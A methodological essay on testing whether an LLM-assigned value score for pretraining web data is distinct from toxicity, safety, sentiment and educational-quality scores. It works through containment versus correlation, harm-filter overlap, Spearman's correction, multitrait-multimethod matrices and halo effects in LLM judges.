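In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) built a safety score for SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model that they wanted to make safe during pretraining rather than afterwards. The score runs from 0 to 5, and higher scores mean more harmful text, so it should correlate negatively with a value score.

The team started with the FineWeb pages that Penedo and colleagues had used to train their educational-quality classifier. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, gave each page a safety score and a short reason for it, such as terrorism or financial advice. The team then switched to two cheaper scorers: Qwen 2.5-7B, a language model given the same prompt, and a small embedding model they had fine-tuned on labelled examples. The final score is the higher of the two, because the team preferred flagging some safe pages to missing harmful ones.

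Taking the higher score increases false alarms. Suppose that each scorer wrongly flags 3% of safe pages and that their mistakes are unrelated. The final score is then wrong for

1 − 0.97² ≈ 5.9%

of safe pages. If the embedding model treated most pages about war as harmful, the final score would include all of those mistakes, even where Qwen had read the page correctly. The team has published an embedding classifier, but a tester who runs only that classifier isn't reproducing the score that the team used on its corpus.

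A value score is harder to distinguish from a safety score than from a toxicity score. Maini and colleagues list harms for a related dataset that include fraud, hacking, disinformation and privacy violations, all of which people can commit politely. A good safety rater should also catch the polished defence of persecution that a toxicity detector misses. But a safety score also covers harm without ill will. Someone who recommends a disastrous investment to a friend may want to help, and should get some credit under a rubric about concern for others.

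### Sentiment and moral word lists

A sentiment score measures how positive or negative a text is. The simplest method takes a list of rated words and averages the ratings of those that appear in the text. If "celebrated" and "joy" are each rated +3, "died" is rated -3 and "grieve" is rated -2, then "We celebrated with joy as the soldiers drove the families out" scores +3 even though it approves of cruelty, while "My sister died there and I still grieve" scores -2.5.

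A classifier trained on labelled text, such as product reviews, can use context and handles phrases like "not good" better, but it still predicts whether the writer is pleased. The more a writer cares about the victims of a massacre, the more negative their writing about it may be.

The correlation between sentiment and value could therefore change sign with the subject. It is probably positive across the web, since thank-you notes are kind and cheerful while abuse is neither. Among pages about war and persecution, it should be negative, because condemnation and mourning sound negative while boasts about a victory may sound positive. A tester can calculate both correlations, and if the value score still rises with sentiment on those pages, the scorer is probably giving higher scores for a cheerful tone.

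Moral-foundations dictionaries, which list words that researchers associate with care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, have a similar weakness. They usually separate virtues, such as kindness, from vices, such as cruelty. Counting both kinds of care words measures how much a page is about care, so an attack on cruelty and a defence of it can get the same score. Subtracting the vice words from the virtue words gives the score a direction, but most virtue words are positive and most vice words are negative, so the result will overlap with a word-list sentiment score. Word counts also ignore negation, so "It was cruel to starve them" and "It was not cruel to starve them" each count as containing one vice word.

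For this reason, a correlation between moral-dictionary scores and sentiment is poor evidence about a value score that a language model assigns from a rubric. The model can take the "not" into account, but it may do so unreliably.

### How a small correlation can hide full containment

Take an invented corpus of 10,000 documents, of which 100 are toxic. A value scorer rates 5,000 documents as low, and all 100 toxic documents are among them. In other words, the low-rated documents fully contain the toxic ones. Another 4,900 documents are low in value but not toxic, and 5,000 are neither. The correlation between the labels "toxic" and "low" is

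(100 × 5,000 − 0 × 4,900) / √(100 × 9,900 × 5,000 × 5,000) ≈ 0.10.

The value scorer gave every toxic document a low rating, which means a low value score, yet the correlation between toxicity and value is only -0.10. This is the strongest negative correlation possible with these numbers of toxic and low-rated documents. A tester who saw only the correlation might conclude that the two scores are almost unrelated.

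A much worse detector of toxic text can produce the same figure. Suppose that another scorer rates only 200 documents as low, and that 16 of them are toxic:

| | Broad scorer | Narrow scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Documents rated low | 5,000 | 200 |
| Toxic documents rated low | 100 of 100 | 16 of 100 |
| Low-rated documents that are toxic | 2% | 8% |
| Correlation of value with toxicity | -0.10 | -0.10 |

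Testers should therefore report the two middle rows. The share of toxic documents that the scorer rates low shows whether a value filter could replace a toxicity filter. The broad scorer's filter could, because it would remove all 100 toxic documents, but the narrow scorer's would leave 84 of them. The share of low-rated documents that are toxic shows whether a toxicity filter could replace the value filter. It couldn't replace either scorer's filter, because it would leave 4,900 of the broad scorer's low-rated documents and 184 of the narrow scorer's.

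A scorer that rated half the corpus as low at random would catch about 50 of the 100 toxic documents, so the broad scorer does twice as well as chance. The narrow scorer catches 16, eight times the 2 expected by chance. It misses most toxic documents, but its low ratings are more closely tied to toxicity.

Containment also looks different in different corpora. If a scorer rates half of the documents as low, including every toxic one, and *t* is the share of documents that are toxic, the correlation is

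−√(t / (1 − t)).

For C4, where 0.6% of documents count as toxic at a cut-off of 0.5, this gives a correlation of -0.08. Welbl and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of 4.3% for the training corpus of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, which gives -0.21. The correlation is more than twice as strong in GPT-2's corpus, even though the value scorer does the same thing in both.

Using the full value score instead of a yes-or-no label strengthens the correlation only a little. If 1% of documents are toxic and their value scores average two standard deviations below the mean of the whole corpus, the correlation between value score and the toxic label is only -0.20.

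#### The correlation among non-toxic documents

A tester should also remove the toxic documents and correlate the value and toxicity scores of the rest, to see whether value scores vary with milder rudeness in ordinary text.

The overall correlation between value and toxicity scores is a poor guide to whether they are distinct, because a few documents can dominate it. Suppose that 99% of documents have toxicity scores with an average of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.04, while the other 1% all score 0.80. The difference between the two groups accounts for about 79% of the variance in toxicity scores. An ordinary (Pearson) correlation would mostly reflect how the value scores of that 1% differ from the rest. A rank (Spearman) correlation would mostly reflect the other 99%, including differences between toxicity scores such as 0.01 and 0.02 that may mean very little.

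If the correlation among non-toxic documents is strong, the value scorer may be little more than a sensitive toxicity detector. If it is weak, something other than toxicity explains the low ratings of the 4,900 non-toxic documents. That could be the values they express, but it could also be clumsy prose or an unpopular topic.

### How far harm filters agree with each other

Existing harm filters overlap in the same lopsided way. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) took five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from an August 2024 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. To learn which groups of people the filters affect, they looked for mentions of people with entries in Wikidata, a public database, and found about 128,000 per sample. They then applied seven filters to the text around those mentions.

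Two filters flag any sentence that contains a word from a list. One list is linked to the image company Shutterstock, and its most frequent matches were mainly about sex and pornography. The other is a version of HateBase, a collection of hate-speech terms. Three more are classifiers: Perspective API, the open-source tool profanity-check, and a simple FastText classifier trained on comments. The researchers counted a sentence as harmful if Perspective API or profanity-check gave it a probability of at least 0.8, or if the FastText classifier labelled it as hate speech. The last two filters judge quality by comparing a document with either Wikipedia or OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted.

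Perspective API flagged 459 sentences, profanity-check 2,155 and the FastText classifier 2,649. Profanity-check also flagged 90% of the sentences that Perspective flagged, and the FastText classifier flagged 77% of them. The two larger sets overlapped less, and profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the FastText classifier flagged.

The counts are enough to work out the overlap in the other direction. They also give an approximate correlation between the yes-or-no flags, because flagged sentences are a tiny part of the total:

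| Pair of classifiers (A, B) | Share of A's flags that B shares | Share of B's flags that A shares | Approximate correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API, profanity-check | 90% | 19% | 0.42 |
| Perspective API, FastText | 77% | 13% | 0.32 |
| FastText, profanity-check | 36% | 44% | 0.40 |

Profanity-check flags nearly everything Perspective flags, while the FastText classifier and profanity-check each miss more than half of what the other flags. Yet the correlations for the two pairs are almost the same, at 0.42 and 0.40, so reporting only the correlations would hide the most useful difference between the pairs.

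These figures also show that filters with roughly the same purpose can agree only weakly. Perspective API and the FastText classifier both try to detect offensive language, yet their correlation is about 0.32. A correlation of 0.3 between the removals of a value filter and those of a toxicity filter would therefore not prove that the value filter does something new. Part of the disagreement comes from the cut-offs, since a lower one for Perspective API would have flagged more sentences. Testers should compare the full scores where they can and use several toxicity detectors, because a value score might differ from one and closely follow another.

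Stranisci and Hardmeier counted sentences that mention a known person, not whole documents, and did not score anything for values, so their results don't show how a value filter would compare with these seven. They do show that what counts as "harmful" differs between filters. For example, the occupation that the word lists and classifiers removed most often among Western women was pornographic actor, which isn't among the most common occupations in the unfiltered text. A value score that agreed with these filters might be detecting sexual content rather than bad values.

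### Documents on which the scores should differ

Four kinds of document are especially useful for separating a value score from toxicity and sentiment. The scores below are invented. They show what good scorers might return, except for the toxicity scores, which allow for a detector that reacts to words and subjects. Safety scores run from 0 to 5, with higher scores for more harmful text, and sentiment scores run from -1 to +1.

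| Document | Value | Toxicity | Safety | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survivor's testimony about a prison camp | +3 | 0.40 | 2 | -0.8 |
| Angry condemnation of a massacre | +8 | 0.45 | 2 | -0.7 |
| Article that quotes slurs to explain their history | +2 | 0.85 | 2 | -0.3 |
| Courteous case for starving a besieged town | -9 | 0.08 | 4 | +0.2 |

The survivor's testimony describes the guards' cruelty in detail but doesn't endorse it. A value scorer that gave it -6 would be rating the guards' behaviour instead of the testimony. Whether the right score is 0 or +3 depends on the rubric, since a plain account may express no view about what happened.

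The condemnation is harder for a toxicity detector to classify because the writer may call the killers animals as an insult, which could well be toxic under Perspective API's definition. The page should still score high on a rubric about concern for others, but it might not if the rubric also values respect for opponents. The developer has to decide before the test whether to include that value.

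An article about slurs contains the same words as hate speech, so word lists can't be used to separate the two. Word lists also flag harmless text. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's samples, the five most frequent matches for the HateBase list included "slave" and "married to", which appear in many history pages and biographies.

The argument for starving a town contains no insults and has a mildly optimistic tone, so a toxicity filter and a filter that selects for positive sentiment would both keep it.

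Across the four documents, value has a correlation of 0.59 with toxicity and -0.90 with sentiment. We'd expect the opposite signs on ordinary web pages, where hateful text is toxic and kind text is cheerful. A scorer that mainly tracks toxicity or mood can't produce this reversal. A real test would need dozens of documents of each kind, written by different people about different events.

The correlation between value and safety is -0.93, so these cases do not separate the two. Separating them requires pages that are harmful but well meant. For example, a parent might lovingly recommend treating pneumonia with a dangerous home remedy. If that page scored +5 for value and 4 for safety, adding it would weaken the correlation to -0.54. Pages that express contempt but carry little risk, such as a rich man's essay on why he never helps anyone, would weaken it further.

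#### A page about a lynching

Maini and colleagues reproduce a real web page that illustrates the difference between describing harm and endorsing it. The page shows a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, with a description of the photograph and of the popularity of such postcards as souvenirs, and ends with a sign-in notice for comments. The team used a language model to rewrite potentially unsafe pages like this one with more context. In the new version, a child asks about the postcard, and a parent explains that people did terrible things because of racism and that everyone deserves kindness.

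The original expresses almost no view, so its value score should be near 0. The rewritten version describes the same event but should have a clearly positive score. Pairs like this are useful because they hold the subject fairly constant, but the rewriting also changed the length, format and prose quality, so they aren't a clean test.

#### Well-written reports on war and protest

Parmar and colleagues found the same tension on a much larger scale. They analysed more than 90 Common Crawl snapshots, up to August 2023, using classifiers for quality, toxicity, subject and type of text. Of the 27 subjects, "sensitive subjects" had the third-highest share of high-quality documents, but also a high level of toxicity. Most documents in this category were news articles, which the researchers take to be well-written reports on topics such as war and protests. They conclude that toxicity filters can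 remove good documents, and suggest that this is why such filters made some earlier models less accurate.

This is plausible, but the result describes a whole category rather than individual documents. The high-quality documents may be careful news reports, while the toxic ones are abusive rants about the same events. In that case, a toxicity filter would correctly remove the rants.

Parmar and colleagues told their annotators to rate any text with toxic content as low quality, so an annotator who gave a war report a high rating presumably didn't consider it toxic. If the toxicity detector flagged the same report, the subject probably triggered the flag. A tester could check this by counting the documents that score high on both quality and toxicity, then reading a sample of them. A value scorer should give such reports roughly neutral scores if they take no side.

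### Quality scores that already contain safety

The instruction to rate toxic text as low quality also makes the quality score partly a measure of toxicity. If a value score correlates with quality, some of the correlation may come from toxic documents that score low on both.

This matters more when toxic documents are more common. Suppose value and quality are unrelated among non-toxic documents, and toxic documents average three standard deviations lower on both. If 1% of documents are toxic, they alone create a correlation of about 0.08 between value and quality. If 5% are toxic, the correlation is about 0.30. The effect is small in cleaned web text but could mislead a tester who deliberately adds toxic documents to the sample.

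In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) include safety directly in their filter. They had GPT-4o rate 500,000 documents on nine criteria and trained a small model to imitate the ratings. The filter keeps only documents that reach a minimum score on each of writing, coherence, completeness and safety. It reduced their collection from 34.2 billion to 23.2 billion documents. Most rejected documents failed because of broken formatting, such as garbled text, so safety probably accounts for a small part of the reduction.

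The safety rubric scores each document either 0, if it involves serious problems such as pornography, gambling, violence and horror, or 1, if its main content is unrelated to them. The rubric doesn't distinguish between describing violence and approving of it. A survivor's testimony is mainly about violence, so GPT-4o could reasonably give it a 0, and the safety filter would then remove a page that a value filter would keep.

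CuraWeb has few openly violent or pornographic pages left for a value filter to remove. Its pages therefore vary less in safety than those on the wider web, which would make the value score look less related to safety (range restriction). To compare a value score with quality alone, a tester could use the four scores that Li and colleagues add up to measure content value: knowledge, educational value, practical helpfulness and reasoning. Safety isn't included, but GPT-4o rated all nine criteria in response to one prompt, so its judgment of a page's safety could still have influenced the other scores (a halo effect).

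DataMan mixes the two as well, since its sensitivity criterion counts towards the overall score. A tester with access to the separate ratings should leave that criterion out and check whether doing so changes the correlation with value.

Quality filters that don't include safety may remove very little harmful text. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that the filter based on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences in their samples but at least 90.5% of those that the word lists or harm classifiers had flagged. The filter based on OpenWebText kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of the flagged ones. They conclude that quality is no proxy for safety. Both filters kept flagged sentences at a higher rate than others, perhaps because articles about actors, crimes and wars resemble the reference texts more than sales pages do.

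FineWeb-Edu's educational filter, by contrast, seems to have removed some text of the kind found on hateful forums. So the overlap between quality and harm depends on which quality score is used. A value score could be largely redundant with CuraWeb's filter and still remove a lot of text that a Wikipedia-style filter keeps.

### Data for measuring the overlap

Testers can calculate several of these correlations without collecting new toxicity or safety ratings. The FineWeb subset that Maini and colleagues annotated may be the most convenient source. Its pages already have educational ratings from Llama and safety ratings from GPT-4o-mini, so the two scores don't share a rater. A tester would only need to match the two sets of ratings by page and add value scores.

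LilMoo, a Hindi language model project, has 320,000 Hindi documents rated for both educational quality and toxicity. ClassiCC-PT, a collection of Portuguese web text, has annotations for both too. These ratings can be used to check whether educational quality and toxicity overlap as they do in English. Neither dataset includes value scores, and a rubric written in English may need changes before it works for Hindi or Portuguese text.

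A simple random sample is an inefficient way to test how the value scorer rates toxic documents, because it would contain few of them. If 1% of the Hindi documents are toxic, a random sample of 10,000 would contain only about 100 toxic ones. If the value scorer rated half of those low, the margin of error on that share would be about 10 percentage points either way. Scoring 2,000 toxic documents and 8,000 others would reduce the margin to about 2 points without increasing the number of documents scored. Toxic documents would then make up 20% of the sample instead of 1%, so the tester must weight the two groups by their actual shares of the Hindi documents before calculating the overall correlation or the share of low-rated documents that are toxic.

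## Allowing for noisy scores and shared annotators

A tester can choose the right documents and still get a misleading correlation between a value score and an educational score. Random noise in either score lowers the correlation, so the scores look more distinct than they are. If the same language model annotates both, its mistakes about a page can push both scores in the same direction and inflate the correlation.

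### Spearman's correction for noise

The psychologist Charles Spearman published the standard correction for noise in 1904. It divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of score 1 × reliability of score 2).

Suppose that a value score and an educational score have an observed correlation of 0.60, and that their reliabilities are 0.70 and 0.80. The corrected correlation is

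0.60 / √(0.70 × 0.80) ≈ 0.80.

The variance that the two scores share rises from 36% to 64%, so an overlap that looked moderate is in fact large.

The correction works because random errors in one score are uncorrelated with random errors in the other. These errors don't change the covariance of the two scores, but they increase the variance of each. A correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, so noise moves the correlation toward zero.

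Even a little noise can noticeably lower the correlation between two sets of scores. *EviDial* (2026), a paper on predicting depression with language models, gives the example of raters who each get 5% of yes-or-no labels wrong at random. If half of the true labels are "yes", the labels from any two of these raters will have a correlation of only 0.81, although both raters are judging the same thing.

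### Which reliability belongs in the formula

A tester estimates reliability by scoring the same documents twice, and the result depends on what changes between the two rounds. Zhu (2026) points out in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* that if nothing changes, the comparison measures only the randomness in how the model generates its answer. Rewording the prompt would also show how much the score depends on the wording, and using a different model or person would show how much it depends on the rater.

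The difference can be large. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, twelve language models each scored 977 Portuguese essays three times. The paper's breakdown of variance by source implies a correlation of about 0.91 between two runs of the same model, but only about 0.72 between single runs of two different models. If a tester observed a correlation of 0.60, the corrected figure would be 0.66 using 0.91 for both reliabilities, and 0.83 using 0.72.

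Repeated runs can make a score look free of noise. Much of the variation between runs came from the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. With the temperature at zero, one model gave identical scores every time, so its reliability across runs was 1.00 and Spearman's formula would have made no correction. Yet none of the twelve models had a correlation above 0.56 with the human scores.

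The right reliability estimate depends on the claim. If a developer only wants to know whether one particular value score duplicates one particular educational score, the model's stable quirks are part of the score, and repeated runs give the right estimate. But if the claim is that the values in a document are distinct from its educational quality, those quirks are errors, and the tester needs an estimate that counts them, from different models or, better, from different people. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, recommend deciding what counts as a repeat before looking at the data.

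The reliability must also match the number of runs behind each score. If a single run has a reliability of ρ, the average of *K* runs has a reliability of

K × ρ / (1 + (K − 1) × ρ).

Averaging three runs would raise a value score's reliability from 0.70 to 0.875. In the example above, a tester who used 0.875 to correct a correlation between single-run scores would get 0.72 instead of the right answer, 0.80.

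Finally, the reliability estimate has to come from the same kind of documents as the correlation, because reliability falls when the documents differ less (another effect of range restriction). For example, Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, check short science answers against ten-item checklists, and calculated a common statistic for how well the items on a checklist agree. It was 0.522 for the model's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct verdicts, so it reflected almost nothing about the model. In simulations with the model's error rate held constant, the statistic ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers varied. Someone using a value rubric made up of yes-or-no items could easily mistake this statistic for a measure of the scorer's accuracy.

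The educational score's reliability can't be used as an estimate of the value score's either, because reliability can vary with the quality being rated. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found reliabilities of 0.70 to 0.87 when models rated chat replies for naturalness, coherence and engagingness, but lower reliability when they rated understandability.

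### Putting an interval on the corrected correlation

The corrected correlation combines three estimates, each with sampling error. The simplest way to get an interval for it is to calculate one for the observed correlation and divide both ends by the same square root. With 400 documents, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.60 is 0.53 to 0.66, which becomes 0.71 to 0.88 after correction.

This interval is too narrow because it treats the reliabilities as known. Moss (2019), in *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error*, criticizes the usual methods for this and proposes one that allows for error in all three estimates. If the tester had estimated each reliability from a separate set of 100 documents, the interval would be 0.70 to 0.92 by a rough calculation.

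An alternative is bootstrapping, in which a computer draws a new sample from the tester's documents thousands of times, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the correlation each time. Rönkkö and Cho report that a refined version works well for corrected correlations. The tester should also recalculate the reliabilities in every draw. Moss notes that at least one published bootstrap method holds them fixed.

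None of this helps much when a reliability is close to zero, because dividing by such a small number can produce almost any value. Li and Ni had this problem with two measures of how hard an image is for a neural network to learn. They applied Spearman's correction separately to 100 classes of images, using two training runs for each measure. The corrected correlation fell outside the possible range of -1 to 1 in 70 classes, and the largest was about 24,000.

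They propose correcting only if both reliabilities pass a significance test, and then dividing by the upper ends of their confidence ranges. In simulations with 50 items and reliabilities of 0.2, this rule made no correction 87% of the time. With 500 items it usually made one, and the average squared error was 0.048, compared with 0.105 without correction.

The rule deliberately errs towards correcting too little, and too small a correction makes a value score look more distinct than it is. A tester who wants to rule out redundancy should look at the top of the interval instead. With reliabilities of 0.2, Li and Ni's intervals were about 1.9 wide on average, nearly the full range from -1 to 1. An interval that wide is consistent with either a redundant or a distinct value score, so the tester would need more ratings.

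### Cut-offs for "not distinct"

Researchers who develop questionnaires often compare the corrected correlation with a fixed threshold. A popular statistic, the heterotrait-monotrait ratio, divides the average correlation between items from different scales by the typical correlation between items from the same scale. By convention, researchers treat two scales as not distinct if the ratio is above 0.85, or 0.90 on a more lenient standard. Rönkkö and Cho show that the ratio is Spearman's correction with a particular estimate of reliability.

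Their own scheme rates the problem by the upper end of the confidence interval. A value below 0.8 indicates no problem, 0.8 to 0.9 a marginal one, 0.9 to 1 a moderate one, and 1 or above a severe one.

These conventions can lead to different conclusions from the same data. The corrected correlation of 0.80 is below both the 0.85 and 0.90 cutoffs, so the value score would count as distinct from educational quality. But under Rönkkö and Cho's scheme, the correlation's interval of 0.70 to 0.92 indicates a moderate problem. If the tester rated more documents and the upper end fell to 0.88, the problem would become marginal, although the scores themselves had not changed.

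A bigger objection is that a fixed cut-off doesn't account for the overlap expected from the definitions. A corrected correlation of 0.79 between cruelty and toxicity would pass all of these thresholds, even in the invented collection where perfect scorers had a correlation of only 0.56. Conversely, benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) are neighbours on Schwartz's circle. If careful readers' ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.88, good scorers should reproduce it and would therefore fail the 0.85 cut-off.

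Under Rönkkö and Cho's definition, two measures have discriminant validity if their correlation, after correction for measurement error, is low enough to regard them as measuring different things. The definition sets no numerical cutoff, yet none of the articles they reviewed from three journals treated discriminant validity as a matter of degree. A developer has good reason to do so, because a value score with a corrected correlation of 0.80 with another score still has 36% of its reliable variance unexplained by that score. Whether this justifies a separate filter depends on which documents the filter would add or remove. It's therefore more useful to report the corrected correlation with its interval than to report a pass or fail.

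### Separating the annotator from the attribute

Spearman's correction is only valid if the errors in the two scores are unrelated. When they are related, the observed correlation is

true correlation × √(ρ₁ × ρ₂) + e × √((1 − ρ₁) × (1 − ρ₂)),

where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the reliabilities and *e* is the correlation between the errors. Suppose that the true correlation is 0.40, the reliabilities are again 0.70 and 0.80, and the errors have a correlation of 0.50. Noise lowers the correlation to 0.30, and the shared errors raise it to 0.42. The tester would see almost the right figure by luck. Correcting for noise alone would then turn 0.42 into 0.56, which is much further from the truth.

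Li and Ni found an error correlation of 0.28 between two scores from the same training run, and avoided it by taking the scores from different runs. A tester can do the same with a language model by asking for the value score and the educational score in separate calls. Chance errors in one response will then be unrelated to those in the other. But separate calls won't remove a consistent bias, such as scoring well-written pages too high for kindness.

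Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix can expose this kind of habit because it includes a second annotator. In the invented matrix below, a language model and a panel of people rated the same documents for values and educational quality. Reliabilities are in brackets.

| | Model: value | Model: educational | People: value | People: educational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model: value | (0.90) | | | |
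| Model: educational | 0.62 | (0.92) | | |
| People: value | 0.49 | 0.26 | (0.70) | |
| People: educational | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.35 | (0.78) |

The model's scores correlate with people's scores at 0.49 for value and 0.56 for educational quality. Both correlations are higher, as they should be, than the 0.26 between one annotator's value score and the other's educational-quality score.

The two figures should also be higher than the correlation between value and educational quality within each annotator. That correlation is 0.35 for the people, which is below both figures, but 0.62 for the model, which is too high. The model's value scores correlate more strongly with its own educational scores than with the people's value scores, which is characteristic of a halo effect.

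If considerate pages really tended to be educational, the people's two scores would also have a high correlation in the matrix, perhaps 0.60, and so would the model's value score and the people's educational score.

Campbell and Fiske also required the attributes to be related in the same pattern for every annotator. Two attributes give only one correlation per annotator, so there is no pattern to compare. Adding toxicity would give three correlations, and the tester could check whether value is more closely related to toxicity than to educational quality in both the model's scores and the people's.

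The matrix also gives a better estimate of the true correlation. If the model's errors are unrelated to the people's, it is

√((0.26 × 0.26) / (0.49 × 0.56)) ≈ 0.50.

Spearman's correction applied to the model's scores alone gives 0.68. The lower figure, 0.50, is unaffected by the model's biases, except those that people share. If the panel also mistakes polish for kindness, 0.50 is still too high. To check whether it does, the tester would have to edit documents.

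#### How many people and documents it takes

The human half of the matrix needs several readers per document because individual readers' scores are noisy. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), pairs of people had average correlations of about 0.30 to 0.45 when they rated answers for task quality, linguistic acceptability and hallucinations. If two readers of a value rubric had a correlation of 0.35, the tester would need to average the scores of about eight readers per document to reach a reliability of 0.80.

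The readers must also score enough documents. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) reviewed how researchers check measurements made by language models and found that some relied on very small human-labeled samples, such as 50 posts out of 68,000. With 50 documents, the correlation of 0.49 between the model's and the people's value scores would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.25 to 0.68. Because that interval includes 0.62, the tester couldn't tell whether the true correlation was lower than 0.62 and so couldn't confirm the halo effect in the matrix.

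Averages over a mixed collection can mislead as well. *EviDial* reports a matrix of this kind, with nine symptoms of depression as the attributes and five rating protocols as the methods. The average correlation was 0.74 for the same symptom under different protocols and 0.31 for different symptoms under the same protocol. These averages were 0.84 and 0.51 in the Chinese data, and 0.55 and 0.05 in the English data. The overall averages describe neither language's data well, and the paper doesn't present them as confirming validity. A tester with documents in several languages should therefore make a separate matrix for each language.

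### How strong the halo effect is in language models

In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024), Hu, Gao and colleagues found early evidence that language models confuse different criteria even when these are clearly defined. They first defined 11 aspects of a text's quality, to rule out vague wording as the cause of any confusion. They then designed 18 kinds of edit, each aimed at a particular aspect, and observed how the models' ratings changed. An edit that only makes a text less fluent, for example, shouldn't affect its score for relevance.

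Those models are now old, and later studies have tried to measure the halo effect directly and compare it with the halo effect in human raters. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, the most detailed attempt here, Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli registered the hypotheses and analysis before collecting any data. Each model rated the Portuguese essays on five competencies. He used a statistical model to remove the overall quality of each essay, the severity of each rater and the difficulty of each competency, then correlated what was left of the five ratings. A positive correlation suggests a halo effect.

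The halo effect averaged 0.264 across the twelve language models, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49. The registered comparison group, trained human raters of English essays, averaged 0.148. The gap only just exceeded the preset margin of 0.10, but it seemed to show that language models have a stronger halo effect than people.

However, the models and the people had rated different essays in different languages, using different rubrics. Sunkavalli therefore had the models rate the English essays on the same traits as the people, and the result reversed:

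| | Language models (median) | Two trained people |
|---|---|---|
| First set of English essays | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Second set of English essays | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

He hadn't planned this check, and he considers the question unresolved. People's halo was between 0.00 and 0.26 when he analysed their ratings alone, but between 0.36 and 0.59 when he analysed them together with the models' ratings. A halo figure from one study therefore can't serve as a benchmark for another. To find out whether a value scorer has an unusually strong halo effect, a tester needs people and the model to rate the same documents with the same rubric, and should analyse both sets of ratings together.

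A shared annotator can also create a correlation if it changes partway through scoring. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced version 4.5, essay scores fell by 133 points out of 1,000, or about three-quarters of a standard deviation of the human scores. If a tester scored half of the documents with each version, and value and educational scores both fell by three-quarters of a standard deviation, two otherwise unrelated scores would have a correlation of about 0.12. The tester can avoid this by using one version throughout, or by subtracting each version's average from its scores if documents were assigned to the versions at random.

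### Why a second language model is not an independent method

The matrix is only informative if the two methods used to fill it in make different mistakes. Language models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, so using two of them would be less informative than using a model and a panel of people, though much cheaper.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to say whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. One hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with the majority. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. He then used a standard formula to work out how many independent judges would provide as much information as the nine models:

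9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

Adding more similar models could never raise the total above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. For people, the limit was 5.8. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. Difficulty explains only a little of this, since the average correlation dropped to 0.06 when Kohli shuffled each model's errors among pairs of similar difficulty.

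Judging hate speech is closer to judging values than judging sentence logic is. In *Rating the Raters* (2026), nine language models agreed with one another more than people did on nine of ten questions about online comments. On whether a comment was hate speech, agreement was 0.86 among the models and 0.66 among people, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the models also matched the typical human answer least well on this question. Even so, overall scores based only on models had a rank correlation of 0.92 with scores based only on people, so the models ordered comments much as people would despite their shared errors.

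*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found the same pattern with recent models. It compared three inexpensive language models with Jev, a classifier that returns only probabilities. On all seven sets of texts with graded human ratings, the four models agreed more with each other than with the human ratings. When Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Some of the low agreement with people could be due to noise in the human ratings or to conventions that the raters followed but the rubrics didn't state.

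Using two language models as annotators could therefore make a value score look better or worse than it is. If both tend to overlook politely worded cruelty, their value scores will agree and seem valid. If both reward polished prose, one model's value score will follow the other's educational score, and the shared bias will look like a real overlap between values and educational quality. The Llama and GPT-4o-mini ratings of FineWeb pages are open to the same kind of bias. A second language model is a useful partial check, but an annotator should be a person or something that works very differently to count as a separate method in the matrix.

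### One prompt or separate prompts

A tester who uses one language model for several scores has to decide whether to ask for them together. In *MoVa*, Chen, Sun and colleagues recommend putting all of the moral concepts in a single prompt. In their tests on Reddit comments, this raised F1 by between 0.03 and 0.25 compared with asking about each concept separately. F1 for authority rose from 0.21 to 0.43.

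They think the improvement comes from relationships between the labels. To test this, they again asked about one concept at a time but told the model which other concepts it had already found in the comment. F1 improved by 0.09 to 0.29, about as much as with the single prompt.

That explanation is also the reason for concern, because a prompt can make each label more accurate while exaggerating how closely the concepts are related. A test of discriminant validity depends on that relationship. Suppose that 100 comments express care, that 60 of them also express fairness, and that the model can't distinguish those 60 from the rest. If it labels all 100 as expressing fairness, it will be right about 60 of them, and its F1 may well improve. But the labels will show fairness in every comment that expresses care, when the true share is 60%.

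Separate prompts reduce the halo effect but don't remove it. Sunkavalli had six of the cheaper models rate 125 essays again, with a separate call for each competency. The median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six models improved. The extra calls needn't be very expensive, since Rao and Callison-Burch report that when each criterion is judged separately, the cost rises much less than the number of requests.

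Rubric length also matters. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found that short keyword descriptions generally worked better than full guidelines when models rated several traits at once, and suggested that long descriptions interfere with one another. For a single overall score, longer descriptions often worked better. A constitution or detailed value rubric is long, so it should probably have its own prompt.

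The two findings can both be true because they involve different combinations of scores. Chen and colleagues combined concepts from the same moral framework, where knowing one label helps predict another. They didn't add educational quality or readability, and there's little reason to think that a rating for good teaching would help a model recognise cruelty. A developer can reasonably score all ten Schwartz values in one prompt to get better labels, as long as the educational score comes from a separate call. A tester studying how the values relate to each other should also score each value separately.

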